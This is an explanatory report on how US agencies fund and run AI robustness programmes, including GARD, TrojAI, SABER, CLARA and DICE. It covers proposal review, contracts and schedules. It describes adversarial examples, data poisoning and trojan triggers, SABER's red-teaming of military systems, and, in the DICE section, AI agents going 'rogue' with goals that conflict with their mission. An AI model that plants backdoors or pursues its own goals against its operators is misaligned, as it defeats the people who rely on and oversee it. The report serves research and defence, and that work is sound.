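# How US defence and science agencies fund research on trustworthy AI: choosing, structuring and measuring robustness programmes

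## Which agencies pay for AI robustness research, and what do they mean by robustness?

The United States government funds research to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliable and hard to deceive. It does much of this through programmes that each pay several outside teams to work on one technical problem for a few years. The agencies most relevant here are DARPA, which serves the military, IARPA, which serves the intelligence services, and two civilian bodies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

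Nearly all of the research concerns machine learning, in which a program (a "model") learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A model that does well in tests can still fail when the weather changes, when somebody puts stickers on a road sign, or when somebody has tampered with the examples it learned from. Robustness usually means continuing to work well under such conditions. The agencies do not all mean the same thing by it, and the difference affects which proposals they fund.

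### The agencies

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US military's agency for high-risk research. The government created it after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. DARPA puts its budget for fiscal year 2026 at $4.322 billion, which covers many fields besides AI, from biology to aircraft. It pays outside organisations to do the research. Its fact sheet for fiscal year 2015, *Creating Breakthrough Technologies for National Security*, lists about 210 government employees, roughly half of them running research programmes, and some 2,000 contracts, grants and other agreements with outside organisations. Those figures are old, but they give an idea of how few officials direct the outside research.

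DARPA's parent department now has two names. *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), an executive order of 5 September, allows the Department of Defense to call itself the Department of War in correspondence, public communications and other non-statutory documents. Statutes keep the old name until the law changes. Current documents therefore use both names for the same department, sometimes on the same page.

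IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, plays a similar role for the US intelligence agencies. According to IARPA's *Our Mission*, the government set it up in 2007 as part of the plan establishing the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, because the intelligence agencies wanted an equivalent of the military's DARPA. IARPA passes its results to the agencies it serves rather than deploying them itself. Older IARPA slides list the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the armed services among its customers, and describe programmes of three to five years in which universities and companies do the research.

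NSF is an independent civilian agency that Congress established in 1950 to promote science. It has no research laboratories of its own and works mainly by making grants. NSF estimates that it provides about a quarter of all federal support for basic research at American colleges and universities. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation* reports that roughly 80% of the agency's research and education money goes to colleges, universities and academic consortia.

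NIST differs from the other agencies because it is itself a laboratory. Congress founded it in 1901 to improve the country's measurement infrastructure, and it is now part of the Department of Commerce. NIST (2009) lists measurement science and standards development among its core competencies. Its work on AI robustness is mostly testing and writing definitions. It helped test the results of TrojAI, an IARPA programme on hidden tampering in models, and it is a partner in AIQ, a DARPA programme on predicting what AI systems can do.

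### What can go wrong with a model

NIST and NSF use "robustness" differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that NIST published as voluntary guidance, uses the word for the ability of machine learning systems to withstand attacks on their security and privacy. Ordinary flaws such as inaccuracy are outside its scope. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), lists robustness as one notion of safety, alongside resilience to rare extreme events and reliability under human error, but excludes research on securing systems against adversaries. A proposal for a new defence against doctored images would have suited DARPA but been out of scope for this NSF programme.

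There is a technical reason to keep the two apart. Average performance, the natural measure when nobody is trying to cause a failure, can be badly misleading when somebody is. Suppose a model misreads one image in a thousand. That 0.1% error rate may be tolerable in ordinary use, but an attacker who can find one of the misread images and show the model nothing else gets an error every time.

"Trustworthy" is wider still. It takes in at least five problems, and most programmes deal with only one or two of them.

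Robustness can mean coping with changed conditions. Engineers call it distribution shift when the data a model receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. A drone trained to spot vehicles in clear daylight may miss one in rain or from a steep angle, even though nobody has interfered with it. NSF also worried about what it called silent failures, in which a system outside its familiar conditions reports unwarranted confidence, so the people relying on it get no warning.

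**Adversarial examples** are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a model get them wrong. DARPA used a stop sign as an example when it introduced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), its best-known programme on the subject. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how visual alterations to the sign led a self-driving car's model to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit, though a person would still have recognised a stop sign at once.

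How an attacker finds such an alteration depends on what they know about the model. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes three cases. A "white box" attacker has the model's full details, including its weights (the numbers set by training), and can calculate which changes to the image will most affect the answer. A "black box" attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A "blind" attacker cannot do even that, and typically works out the alteration on another model, hoping it will carry over.

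Researchers often call a model *f* robust at a correctly classified input *x* if *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *δ* whose size is at most a small bound *ε*. This definition depends heavily on how they measure size. DARPA noted in the GARD call that training a model against all such changes was promising because it did not matter which attack algorithm had produced them. But the training was slow and protected the model only under the measure of size that the designer had picked. A sticker changes a small patch of an image a great deal, so a defence against faint changes spread over the whole image may not stop it.

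It is less clear how often such attacks would work outside a laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers have demonstrated attacks on machine learning under real-world conditions. But in *SABER*, its description of a programme that sends attackers against military vehicles and drones, DARPA writes that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risk to fielded systems remains "largely unknown". I don't think these statements conflict, since a sticker could work on a quiet road and fail on a moving target in bad light. However, the stop sign example alone doesn't establish how worried military commanders should be.

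In **data poisoning**, the attacker tampers with the training data instead of the input. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for that programme, gives an example in which someone breaks into the store of data that engineers use to retrain a vehicle's vision system and alters the data. The retrained model performs well on the test range but badly in one environment the attacker has chosen.

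A **trojan**, or backdoor, is a behaviour hidden in a finished model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An adversary could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The model behaves correctly when the patch is absent, and ordinary testing would probably miss the problem because the trigger is rare.

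Poisoning and trojans overlap, since poisoned data is one way to plant a trojan. But an attacker with access to the model may also edit its weights directly, and some poisoning makes a model worse without hiding a trigger in it. IARPA chose to look for trojans in completed models partly because guarding the training data looked impractical. Developers use huge public data sets that nobody can fully monitor. They also adapt models that other people have published, and a trojan can survive the adaptation.

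Even when a model has no attacker and no known fault, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, which describes a programme for vehicles and other machines that learn, calls widely used machine learning techniques "inherently unpredictable" and says they lack the mathematics needed to guarantee correct behaviour. The usual test, a score on a fixed set of examples, covers only those examples. NSF conceded in its 2023 call that checking a safety guarantee for every possible input may be impossible, and asked instead for evidence from realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions.

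DARPA's *AIQ* (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) points out that a language model that answers an exam question correctly may not give the same answer when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. AIQ is an attempt to find mathematics that would predict when a model's abilities will carry over.

### How a programme works

GARD is a convenient example for the vocabulary, because it followed the standard DARPA pattern.

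Each programme begins with a programme manager, the official who conceives it, writes its call for proposals and directs the work. At DARPA, they come from universities, industry, the military or elsewhere in government, and according to DARPA's *Program Managers* they typically stay for less than five years. Programme manager Hava Siegelmann launched GARD.

The call for proposals is usually a broad agency announcement (BAA), which states a problem and lets applicants choose the approach. DARPA published the BAA for GARD on 12 February 2019, with proposals due by 11 April. It asked for theory, defences and ways of testing them. It excluded work that would bring mainly "evolutionary improvements" to existing practice, as well as defences aimed solely at specific attacks.

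Some BAAs cover a whole office and stay open much longer. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide*, published on 22 June 2026, gave researchers a year to submit short summaries of their ideas. The office's interests include AI that soldiers can understand and trust, and ways to reduce the risk that machines act against human interests.

DARPA planned GARD to last 48 months, in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months, and split the work into two technical areas with separate proposals for each. Teams in the first area would develop theories and defences, and DARPA expected to make several awards there. In the second, a single team would build the framework for evaluating those defences. No organisation could hold awards in both areas, so whoever tested the defences would not have built them.

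A performer is an organisation that a programme pays to do research. When several performers work together, one of them, the prime, holds the award and pays the others as subcontractors. Intel, for example, was the prime contractor on a four-year GARD team that it led with the Georgia Institute of Technology. A list of primes can therefore leave out many of the people whose research a programme funds.

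The budgets also distinguish basic from applied research. The Department of Defense's *DoD Financial Management Regulation* (2008) defines basic research as systematic study aimed at greater knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Applied research* defines applied research as work to determine and exploit the potential of scientific discoveries or improvements in technology, excluding the development of a particular product for sale or acquisition. By these definitions, a proof that no defence of a certain type can work would be basic research, and a new method for finding trojans would probably be applied, though according to the Code the two can be hard to separate.

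The distinction between fundamental and other research may matter more to researchers than the one between basic and applied work, because it affects what they can publish. DARPA's 2026 call uses a government definition of "fundamental research" that covers both basic and applied work, provided that scientists would ordinarily publish the results. Department policy is to restrict publication of such work as little as possible. Awards for other research can limit what a team may publish.

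### The main programmes

The programmes below span ten years of funding calls. The earliest is XAI (Explainable Artificial Intelligence). DARPA's *XAI* describes models that could give reasons for their decisions, so that users would know when to rely on them. The newest is CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering). DARPA's *CLARA* proposes to tightly integrate machine learning with automated reasoning, in which AI derives its conclusions by logical steps that a person or another program can check.

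Most of the dates are for announcements and calls for proposals, which come before the research starts. For example, Gunning (2016) presented *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* to prospective proposers in August 2016, but the research began in 2017. For Assured Autonomy, the date is when DARPA (2017) publicly announced the programme.

| Programme | Agency | Dates | The question it asked |
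|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | DARPA | Briefing August 2016; research 2017–2021 | Can a model explain its decisions well enough for people to know when to trust it? |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | Announced August 2017 | How can engineers vouch for the safety of a machine that keeps learning in use? |
| GARD | DARPA | Call February 2019; planned for 48 months | Can a defence hold against broad classes of attack, including ones its designers did not have in mind? |
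| TrojAI | IARPA | Call May 2019; final report published | Can software detect a trojan in a finished model before anyone deploys it? |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, with two private philanthropies | Call February 2023; deadlines May 2023 and January 2024 | Can designers back a claim that a learning system is safe with rigorous evidence? |
| AIQ | DARPA | Programme page undated | Can mathematics predict when a generative model will show an ability and when it will not? |
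| SABER | DARPA | Call March 2025 | How badly can an attacker disrupt AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones in realistic field conditions? |
| CLARA | DARPA | Call February 2026; proposals due April 2026 | Can machine learning and logical reasoning combine into AI whose conclusions people can verify? |

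## Who decides what a programme will study?

A DARPA programme usually starts as one programme manager's idea. To get funding, the manager has to persuade the director of their technical office and then the agency's leadership. Most managers leave within five years, so one who wants to see a four-year programme like GARD through has to win approval soon after arriving.

### The Heilmeier questions

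The pitch has to answer a set of questions that George Heilmeier wrote when he directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977. According to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, the agency uses them to assess every research programme that anyone proposes. Airman Magazine's *AF Chief Scientist* gives all eight, which in slightly different words are:

1. What do you want to do? Explain it with no jargon at all.
2. How do people do it now, and where does current practice fall short?
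3. What is new about your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who cares, and what will change if you succeed?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will it cost?
7. How much time do you need?
8. Which tests, halfway through and at the end, would show that it had worked?

The second and third questions account for much of what later appears in the public call. The eighth is a major reason a robustness programme needs a way to measure robustness. None of the eight is about whether other experts agree with the idea, so in principle a manager can back an approach that most of the field thinks is mistaken.

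The agency also holds a proposers' day, where the manager presents the idea to possible applicants. The manager learns who is interested, and applicants can look for partners. How much the meeting can still change the programme depends on its timing. DARPA held GARD's on 6 February 2019, only six days before it published the call. IARPA held TrojAI's in the same month but did not publish its call until May, which left more time for changes. For MATHBAC, a 2026 DARPA programme on how AI agents communicate, the meeting came two weeks after the call, when the topic was already settled.

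Managers also influence which outside ideas are considered. In its 2026 office-wide call, DARPA urges researchers to ask a programme manager whether their idea is of interest before submitting even a short summary.

IARPA works in much the same way, with managers who propose and run programmes. The clearest difference is that an IARPA manager needs a problem that matters to the intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, describes the programme's purpose as protecting the integrity of AI systems, particularly those crucial to the intelligence community. DARPA does not always tie a programme so closely to a user, and in GARD it ruled out military data sets.

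### The argument for each programme

The published call is the closest thing outsiders have to the manager's successful pitch. It is also written partly to sell the programme, and a manager needs the gap in current research to look large, so its account of the field may not be neutral. Ideas the agency rejects never become calls, so it is hard to tell how often managers are turned down.

Hava Siegelmann launched GARD on the argument that attackers were winning. Researchers would publish a defence, others would find an attack that got around it, and newer attacks needed less and less knowledge of the model. Most defences worked only against particular attacks. DARPA wrote in the call that the field "appears increasingly pessimistic" because good defences seemed harder to design than new attacks. Some theoretical work suggested that attacks on deep neural networks, the layered models behind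 most modern AI, were inevitable. DARPA thought nobody had a full theory of why models are vulnerable, so GARD's first objective was to find one. DARPA suggested that researchers might learn from the immune system, in which several mechanisms work together.

There is some tension in this argument, because if attacks on these models are inevitable, better theory won't produce a perfect defence and can at most show where the limits are. DARPA seems to have allowed for that, since the results expected of the theorists included conclusions about the situations in which a system can be defended at all.

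The argument for AIQ also started from a lack of theory, in this case about testing. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) objected that evaluators were giving AI systems quizzes like the ones people take, even though rewording a question can change a model's answer. Programme manager Patrick Shafto wanted guarantees about how a model's performance would generalise, and thought this required mathematics.

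AIQ rests on an unusually explicit hypothesis, that mathematical foundations, combined with better measurement and modelling, will make it possible to guarantee what an AI system can do, including when an ability will appear and why. DARPA compares this to the mathematics that lets engineers build reliable bridges and jets. The hypothesis could easily be false, because engineers understand the physics of a bridge far better than anyone understands a language model, and there may be no comparably simple theory to find.

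IARPA planned TrojAI from the position of someone acquiring a model, who often can see little or none of the training data. Reese and colleagues say this is why the programme inspected models after training. They add that looking inside finished models could also help researchers understand how AI works. This approach made the problem harder in one respect, because inspectors had to find a hidden behaviour without any record of how it got there. But a method that worked would be useful to buyers who have no influence over the developer.

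SABER came from DARPA's doubts about whether attacks work outside a laboratory. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that in most demonstrations, the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, also said that nobody had fully explored how an enemy might combine several attacks to cause real harm. He wanted to build an AI "red team", a group with permission to attack a system as an enemy would, to show its owners where it is weak.

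CLARA is a response to how companies build AI. Machine learning applies to a wide range of problems and is good at conversation, but it makes errors and its answers are hard to explain or verify. Automated reasoning produces conclusions that a program can check, but it has worked only on narrow problems and can become very slow as the rules get more expressive. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, programme manager Grosof (2026) told possible applicants that industry mostly builds composite systems around machine learning, which gives weak assurance, and that "tacking on" specialised reasoning tools is insufficient. One of his examples is a targeting system that must not fire too close to a school bus. Grosof wants that rule inside the model, where people can inspect its effect on each decision.

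He also had to explain why this would not be impractically slow. Suppose a system reasons about 600 statements, each true or false. Describing every combination takes about 2⁶⁰⁰ probabilities, more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, each group needs only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, for a total of 61,440. CLARA rests partly on the assumption that enough real problems have some structure of this kind.

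CLARA also shows how much of a manager's own research can end up in a programme. To illustrate what logical rules can do, Grosof used a 2015 banking compliance pilot he had worked on. He reported that it was about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process it replaced. He also suggested that teams build on techniques including ErgoAI, a reasoning system on which he has published. This is a natural result of hiring specialists as managers, and not necessarily a bad one. But a different manager facing the same weaknesses in machine learning might well have proposed something other than logic.

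### What the programmes leave out

All five arguments are based on something that current methods cannot do. It is not always as clear what would prove the proposed solution wrong. AIQ has its stated hypothesis. GARD had numerical targets that a defence could miss, but the central idea in its call is not written as a hypothesis. SABER is closer to an investigation of whether the attacks work in the field, and either answer would be useful.

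The calls also limit what applicants may propose. Some of the limits are boilerplate, such as the ban on merely "evolutionary" improvements, which appears in almost the same words in 2019 and 2026. Others are specific to the problem. DARPA listed six subjects as outside GARD's scope:

- **Data theft and privacy.** GARD dealt only with attacks that make a model behave incorrectly.
- **Game theory, strategy and the general use of AI in conflict.** DARPA considered these large problems in their own right, though teams could borrow methods from them.
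- **Attacks on military or other government systems, and work on military data.** GARD was a basic research programme.
- **Robustness to ordinary noise.** An attacker can reliably produce an input that would almost never occur by chance.
- **General cybersecurity.** GARD covered only the weaknesses that come from the machine learning model itself.
- **Methods that only detect attacks.** Detection could be a useful part of a defence, but DARPA did not think it fully addressed the problem.

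GARD's teams also had to rely on published attacks and could not invent new ones to advance their research. This was a drawback, because a good way to find out whether a defence works is to design an attack against it specifically. The evaluation team could, however, adapt published attacks to new situations and add others as they appeared.

Six years later, for its SABER programme, DARPA asked for both new attacks and tests on military systems. It wanted ideas only for techniques and tools that would produce "novel AI attack effects", along with a framework for choosing and using them, so a team proposing only a better defence would have had no reason to apply.

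A narrow scope makes it easier to compare teams, but it can leave problems unstudied unless another programme covers them. TrojAI, for instance, left out methods that search a data set for poisoned examples, while GARD let its teams work on poisoning.

### What changes an agency's priorities

One obvious cause is a change of manager. Bruce Draper, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, took over from Siegelmann before GARD ended. In the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, an interview from after the release of ChatGPT, Draper talked mostly about getting free defensive tools to as many people as possible before large-scale attacks began. GARD was supporting ART, a set of tools for developers, and Armory, a set for people who test AI systems. Draper did not expect anyone to find a single defence that would stay perfect forever, a more modest outlook than the word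 "guaranteeing" in the programme's name suggests.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Draper. The original call already included requests for source code and for a testbed that other organisations could use, and the interviewers worked for an organisation that promotes open-source software, so they were bound to ask about it. The programme most likely kept its structure when the manager changed, but its emphasis moved from theory towards tools.

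New technology can change a programme while it is running. IARPA held TrojAI's proposers' day in the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent text. In 2022 IARPA added a second phase, which covered more kinds of AI and asked teams to remove trojans as well as find them. But according to Reese and colleagues, work on large language models became possible only in February 2023, when Meta released its LLaMA models. These were among the first whose weights researchers could obtain and inspect, so the programme's move into language models depended on Meta's decision to release them.

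The newest calls are about AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. DARPA is particularly interested in what happens when many of them work together.

Most groups of AI agents rely on a central planner to hand out tasks, which may be a fixed script or another AI agent. DARPA's June 2026 call, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, describes the planner as a bottleneck and a single point of failure. If an enemy takes it over, errors can spread through the whole group. Even without an enemy, a complicated mission eventually exceeds what one model can track. DARPA wants the agents to organise themselves instead, and assumes this requires solving two problems together: coordinating the group and keeping each agent to its role.

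The call gives examples of how a team might do each. For coordination, agents could hold a kind of auction. An agent that receives a mission can pass it on, bid for the part it can do and broadcast the rest, or bid for all of it. If an agent fails, the others auction its task again. To keep an agent in its role, a team could record the model's internal activity with the role assigned, *a*₁, and without it, *a*₀. The difference, *r* = *a*₁ − *a*₀, is a direction associated with the role, and adding a multiple of *r* to the model's activity as it runs should push it back towards the behaviour its users want. DARPA cites recent progress on reading and steering models in this way as one reason to start now.

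DICE connects robustness research to the problem of AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. DARPA wants a group of AI agents to cope with members that an enemy has compromised, and with members that go "rogue" by developing their own goals that conflict with the mission. The agency accepts that central planning will remain better for some well-defined work, and it excludes cybersecurity-only test scenarios and small robotics simulations with very detailed physics. It is unclear whether decentralisation makes these systems easier for people to control. An enemy has no central planner to capture, but there may also be no single place from which a person can stop the group. DARPA intends to address this by putting controls on every agent, and the programme will have to show that these controls work.

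MATHBAC comes from a different office, the Defense Sciences Office, and addresses a more theoretical problem. In its call *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (April 2026), DARPA says that people design groups of agents largely by trial and error and judge them by the end result. It proposes treating each agent as a mathematical operator that uses an internal state to turn inputs into outputs. Researchers could then use methods from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, to predict how a group will perform. DARPA limited the work to scientific problems, partly because science has well-organised knowledge and clear ways to check an answer. MATHBAC mainly aims to speed up discovery, so it bears on trustworthy AI only indirectly. Its argument is still very close to AIQ's, which is that people use these systems without a theory that predicts what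 they will do.

### The 2026 reorganisation

Department strategy is the slowest of these influences, but it affects many programmes at once. DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026) reports that DARPA is adding faster deployment of AI and robotics to its long-term research under the second Trump administration. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, describes a wider overhaul that groups it with DARPA and four other bodies and emphasises speed. SABER fits this direction well, since it lasts 24 months, half as long as GARD, and deals with existing systems. CLARA and MATHBAC fit it much less well because they are foundational research. DARPA launched both in 2026, so the new emphasis has not replaced the older kind of programme.

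On 20 May 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that it had renamed the Information Innovation Office, which had launched GARD, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). This revived the name of a 1960s office that had a part in the origins of AI and computer networking. Patrick Lincoln, the office's director, said the name reflected a focus on the first principles of computing. DARPA also renamed its Microsystems Technology Office, and officials suggested that broader office titles would give programme managers more freedom to choose topics.

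The change delayed some applicants by about a month. The office already had a general call open, DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025), which let researchers submit their own ideas for most of the following year. On 21 May, DARPA stopped accepting submissions because of "internal organizational changes", and expected the pause to last until 8 June. On 9 June it extended the pause on new abstracts, the short summaries required before a full proposal. Researchers who already had written encouragement could still send full proposals, according to G2Xchange's page tracking the call, *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide*. The replacement call came out on 22 June.

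The office published the DICE call on 10 June, during the pause, so its planned programmes evidently went ahead, while people with new ideas of their own had to wait.

The new call has three broad themes, which DARPA calls thrusts, down from four in the old one. The office has dropped "fighting in the information domain" as a thrust and added one on large interconnected systems such as power grids and supply chains. Its description of the AI thrust has changed several times since late 2024, when DARPA's *About the Information Innovation Office* called trustworthy AI the main challenge in its research.

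| Date | Name of the AI thrust | What the office wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Proficient AI | Trustworthy AI, including systems that skilled and well-funded adversaries may attack |
| November 2025 | Transformative AI | Trustworthy AI, meaning systems that are competent, deal appropriately with people and act ethically |
| June 2026 | AI Innovation and Execution | Energy-efficient, assured AI that soldiers can trust and understand, with less risk of machines acting against human interests |
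| November 2026 | SI Innovation and Execution | The same as in June, with "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" |

The description no longer mentions attackers after 2024, though security has its own thrust. The 2026 version adds the concern about machines acting against human interests. These descriptions matter to researchers deciding what to pitch, but the office also considers ideas outside its thrusts if they promise a decisive advantage in information or computing.

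A DARPA spokesperson told DefenseScoop in May that both offices had completed the reorganisation and that the agency did not expect to alter its other technical offices in the near term. The new general call is still open, and DARPA has amended it twice, both times in September 2026.

Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, directs agencies to use the term "super intelligence", and DARPA is updating its communications to comply, according to its *About the Information Processing Techniques Office*. So far, the order has changed how that office describes its AI thrust, but not the research itself. The effect elsewhere in the department is less clear. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want the Pentagon to publish more about its renamed AI office, as it did under the old name.

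## How are proposals chosen and teams put together?

Once DARPA publishes a call, research groups usually have about two months to submit a full proposal. DARPA then reviews the proposals, picks some for negotiation and signs agreements with the teams that accept its terms. The steps were much the same for GARD, SABER and CLARA, but the rules on who could take part were very different.

### From abstract to award

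Most groups are well advised to start with an abstract. For GARD, DARPA asked for no more than five pages, due two weeks after the call, answering four questions that largely overlapped with Heilmeier's. For CLARA, applicants had one page of technical content to answer three of Heilmeier's eight questions, according to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026).

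In the SABER call, DARPA promised a written reply to every abstract that followed the rules. The reply would encourage or discourage a full proposal and give a brief technical explanation. An encouraging reply did not guarantee funding. Teams could also submit a full proposal after a discouraging reply or without sending an abstract, and DARPA said it would review these proposals without regard to any earlier feedback.

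The abstract is useful mainly because it can save a team from writing a hopeless proposal. For GARD, a full proposal could include 25 pages on the research and its management, a separate volume justifying the costs, a spreadsheet of the effort for each task, and a summary slide. SABER's applicants also had to declare whether they had used AI tools to prepare the technical volume, and to cite any content from those tools. DARPA said the answer would not affect the evaluation.

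DARPA first removes proposals that break the rules of the call. Reviewers then judge the remaining proposals against the published criteria rather than against each other, because the teams are not all offering to do the same work. Under *Disruptioneering* (2025), the umbrella call through which DARPA launched CLARA, reviewers record each proposal's strengths and weaknesses and decide whether it is "selectable", meaning that its strengths outweigh its weaknesses and that the weaknesses could be fixed without extensive negotiation or a new proposal. DARPA can consult outside experts who sign nondisclosure agreements, but it doesn't have to, so outside scientists have a less certain role than in NSF's peer review.

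DARPA may not fund a selectable proposal, because it also considers how important the work is to its programmes and how much money it has. This probably matters most when a programme needs a mix of skills. For SABER, DARPA planned to combine the winners into a single red team. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that applicants would be selected only on the quality of their proposals, but that DARPA might or might not make several awards for the same skill. A good proposal could presumably lose because DARPA had already found someone else with that skill.

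When DARPA selects a team, it invites the team to negotiate an award. The agency may accept just part of the proposal, fund the work in stages, or end negotiations if they can't agree on terms. DARPA keeps proposals confidential to protect applicants' ideas, so outsiders can't compare winning proposals with losing ones and can't easily tell how closely the agency follows its own selection criteria.

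### What reviewers look for

DARPA listed three criteria for SABER, in descending order of importance:

1. Overall scientific and technical merit. The approach should be innovative, feasible and complete, and the team should have the expertise to carry it out. The proposal should also identify the main technical risks and say how the team will deal with them.
2. Potential contribution and relevance to the DARPA mission. The work should help create technological surprise for national security, and the team should show that it can get its results to researchers, industry or the military. Restrictions on intellectual property count here, because they can stop the government from passing the technology on.
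3. Cost and schedule realism. The budget should reflect what the work will really take, and the schedule should be ambitious but allow for the expected workload.

GARD's criteria were similar, but in 2019 DARPA wanted proposals that made "a viable attempt to achieve project goals" likely, whereas for SABER it wanted a plan that reviewers could expect to achieve the goal. The newer wording sounds less tolerant of failure, but it may just be DARPA's new standard text, since it also appears in the umbrella call for CLARA, a much more speculative programme.

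The third criterion is whether the costs are realistic, and a price too low to cover the work can count against a team. In the SABER call, DARPA warned that too much emphasis on cost could lead applicants to offer "low-risk ideas with minimum uncertainty" and staff the project with junior people. An agency that pays less for a standard product usually gets the same thing, but the easiest way to cut the price of research is often to drop the difficult experiment or the expensive expert that may have made the project worth funding.

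When an applicant to SABER asked how much money to request, DARPA gave no figure. It replied that the programme had a "limited budget" and that proposals should be "competitive in terms of funding", which an applicant could reasonably read as advice to bid low. CLARA's applicants had less to guess because DARPA published a ceiling for each award.

### Contracts, grants and Other Transactions

The type of agreement determines who bears the risk if the research costs more than expected. For GARD, DARPA was open to four types:

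- a procurement contract, under which the government buys research according to detailed federal rules;
- a grant, which supports a project and leaves most of the running of it to the researchers;
- a cooperative agreement, which resembles a grant but involves the agency more closely;
- an Other Transaction, a flexible agreement outside the usual rules for both contracts and grants.

Applicants could ask for the type they preferred, but the government's contracting officer had the final say.

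SABER offered only procurement contracts and Other Transactions. *HR001126CE029*, a page on the government contract tracker HigherGov, shows that Lockheed Martin received a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract after full and open competition. HigherGov lists the same type of contract for BAE Systems. Under this type of contract, the government reimburses the company's allowable costs and pays a fee agreed in advance. The government therefore bears most of the risk of an overrun, but the company does not earn a larger fee by overspending.

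To save time in negotiation, DARPA said in the call that it would consider any fee between 8.6% and 9.6% of estimated costs reasonable.

CLARA uses only Other Transactions, with a fixed payment for each milestone a team completes, however much work the milestone takes. Fixed payments are simpler to administer, but they are a slightly odd fit for high-risk research because they give teams a reason to promise milestones they already know they can reach. DARPA limits this problem by basing the milestones on objectives in its own call.

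Both companies and universities can hold Other Transactions. Under the *Disruptioneering* call, DARPA requires some teams with these agreements to pay at least a third of the cost, depending on the statutory conditions that apply to them. The government may give a team that completes its prototype a follow-on production contract without further competition, which could be worth far more to a company than the research award.

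### How long it takes

Some of the dates below are planned and others are actual. The last date for GARD is the kickoff date that DARPA told applicants to assume in their budgets. The last date for SABER is the date of BAE Systems' award, and the last for CLARA is DARPA's target for making awards.

| Programme | Call published | Proposals due | Award or kickoff | Days from call | Days from proposal deadline |
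|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | 12 February 2019 | 11 April 2019 | 1 December 2019 (planned kickoff) | 292 | 234 |
| SABER | 12 March 2025 | 6 May 2025 | 1 February 2026 (award) | 326 | 271 |
| CLARA | 10 February 2026 | 17 April 2026 | 16 June 2026 (target for awards) | 126 | 60 |

SABER ran late. DARPA had told applicants to plan for a kickoff in early November 2025, but it did not make the BAE Systems award until February 2026, almost nine months after the proposal deadline. Lockheed Martin received its award the same month. Kitware (2026), a software company that will build evaluation tools and take part in the field tests, announced its award on 4 May.

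CLARA belongs to a DARPA scheme that is meant to make awards less than 120 days after "idea inception", which DARPA defines as the day it publishes the call. By then the programme manager has already had the idea and won approval for it, so the target excludes the time spent on that. The scheme would still be much faster than GARD or SABER.

The schedule slipped slightly before proposals were due. DARPA (2026) amended the call to extend the deadline to 17 April and move the target for awards to 16 June, with work to start on 22 June. Applicants now had 66 days to submit, although the umbrella call sets a maximum of 60, and the new award target was 126 days after the call.

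CLARA's applicants therefore had more time to write than GARD's or SABER's. DARPA plans to save time only after the deadline, when standard agreements and fixed payments leave less to negotiate. CLARA is also unclassified, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. DARPA warns in the umbrella call that classified awards may take longer, which could explain part of SABER's delay.

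### Separating researchers from testers

A team that builds a defence has an interest in a test that makes the defence look good. Even without cheating, it could choose attacks it already knows how to stop, or compare its work with an older defence that it has set up badly. DARPA and IARPA try to prevent this by having someone else do the testing.

In GARD, one team built the testbed, which was the software for running attacks against the other teams' defences, and set up the older defences used for comparison. A separate government evaluator designed the scenarios and ran the evaluations. DARPA did not recruit the evaluator through the call, so nobody could compete for the job.

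DARPA said its rule against winning awards in both technical areas was meant to avoid conflicts of interest and keep the test results objective. For this rule, DARPA identified organisations by the code under which they register to do business with the government. A large company can have several such codes, so the rule did not necessarily stop two parts of the same company from winning awards in different areas.

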